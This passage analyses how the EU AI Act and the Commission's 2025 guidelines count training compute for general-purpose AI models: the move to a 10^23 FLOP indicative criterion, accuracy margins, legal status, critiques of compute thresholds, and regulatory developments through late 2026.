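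In a footnote, the European Commission explains the tenfold increase. Several of the earlier examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial developers, such as academic groups and research non-profits, and the Commission decided these did not represent the models the Act should cover. It dropped the two smallest examples and added six others, all above 10^23.

The change also redefined what counts as a lot of training data. Recital 98 refers to models with at least a billion parameters "trained with a large amount of data" but gives no amount. For a model with exactly a billion parameters, the two thresholds imply:

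- 10^22 ÷ (6 × 1 billion) = 1.7 trillion tokens
- 10^23 ÷ (6 × 1 billion) = 17 trillion tokens

The footnote's reason is fair, since the Act covers models that developers supply in the course of a commercial activity. But the AI Office had described its examples as widely used, and a commercial developer could release a model trained with the same amount of compute. Under the higher threshold, many small downloadable models are no longer presumed to be in scope, whoever made them. Their developers no longer need an exact count, because a model at 2 × 10^22, for example, is now at a fifth of the threshold.

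The legal status of the threshold for general-purpose models also changed. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the final version no longer mentions a presumption and calls the threshold "an indicative criterion". The 10^25 threshold remains a legal presumption because it is in the Act.

### What the guidelines settled

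The final text answers many questions about what to count, but it is less strict than the draft about how to calculate.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for general-purpose models | 10^22 FLOP, a presumption that providers could rebut | 10^23 FLOP, an indicative criterion |
| Method | Hardware-based or architecture-based | Any method; the annex describes these two |
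| Accuracy | Approximations valid if they change the result by less than 5 percent | Overall error within 30 percent |
| Parameters in the short formula | Those active in each pass | All parameters, for some large dense models |
| Synthetic data | Counts, with reasonable estimates where records are missing | Counts unless the data is public |
| Estimate due before pre-training | Pre-training compute | Cumulative training compute |

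The draft's 5 percent tolerance covered simplifications in the arithmetic, whereas the final 30 percent margin covers every source of error, so the increase is not a sixfold loosening of the same rule. Those sources include a provider's estimates of training that has not yet happened, which the Commission gives as one reason for the margin.

The draft handled parameters better than the final guidelines do, because its wording was correct for mixture-of-experts models. Providers of those models now have to work out their own version of the formula from the general method.

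The 2025 guidelines give providers a list of inclusions and exemptions, two worked approaches and a standard of accuracy, and require them to document their assumptions. These rules make estimates easier to examine, but two providers with identical models can still choose different methods and report different totals.

### Who decides what the law means

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A provider may therefore count compute differently and defend its approach, but it risks a dispute with the European Commission, which can fine it.

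Following the guidelines carries some risk too. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation without distinguishing public from private data, so the Court could decide that the exemption for public data has no basis in the Act. A provider that relied on it would have a strong argument against a fine, but its model might still cross the systemic-risk threshold. No court seems to have ruled on these questions yet, and until one does, the Commission's reading is the practical standard.

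### Whether better counting would help

Some critics think a better method would only make an unsuitable measure more precise. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper gave too little attention to the use of these thresholds as a first filter.

Epoch AI's criticism is harder to answer because it concerns the count itself. Operations in different stages of training contribute unequally to a model's abilities. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, scored 10 percent on a mathematics competition at the start of its reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Adding these operations to those from pre-training treats them as equivalent. Researchers also know little about how the stages affect each other, so they cannot yet give each one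 a reliable weight.

A model's abilities also depend on its tools. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's model access to a programmer's files and other software. The product's design adds abilities without changing the model's training compute. Users of a downloadable model often add the tools themselves, after the provider has finished counting the compute.

Counting more operations closes obvious loopholes, but if operations differ so much in value, it does not necessarily make the total a better predictor of a model's capabilities.

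Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but argue that the alternatives do worse on the qualities a threshold needs. They recommend regular reviews and want thresholds to identify the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI reaches a similar practical conclusion. It still considers compute useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but also recommends better evaluations and more regulation of particular applications or of whole companies.

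The reply is convincing for a threshold used as a first filter, but less so for one that triggers duties directly, as 10^25 FLOP does until a provider persuades the Commission otherwise. In the second case, inconsistent counting adds another source of error to an already imperfect measure, so a common method would be worth having even if the critics are right about compute.

### The position in late 2026

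The Commission has promised to review its guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. No revised version seems to have appeared by December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July, but these look like mistakes because the content it describes, including the 10^23 threshold, matches the text of 18 July 2025.

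There is little experience of enforcement so far. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Other developers may learn little from the answers, because the Commission requires providers to submit notifications and other documents through a confidential platform, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also prevents companies and researchers from comparing calculations, which is one way a common method might develop.

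The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission does not seem to have adopted such an act since.

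It is not obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same abilities take less compute each year. Falling costs, however, are a reason to raise it, since they bring smaller developers into scope. Either change would leave the rules for counting compute as they are.

EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and border control. Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments mentions no change to how training compute is counted. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* records eleven changes and concludes that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. That would include the 10^25 presumption,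 which has applied since August 2025.

One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

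For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested a standard by then. It points providers to the voluntary code of practice, which it considers comparable to a standard in practice. However, only a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

The high-risk standards took 41 months from the request to the first publication. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a standard for general-purpose models in mid-2030. A method for counting operations is a narrower task and could be quicker. If the standards bodies are late again, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act.
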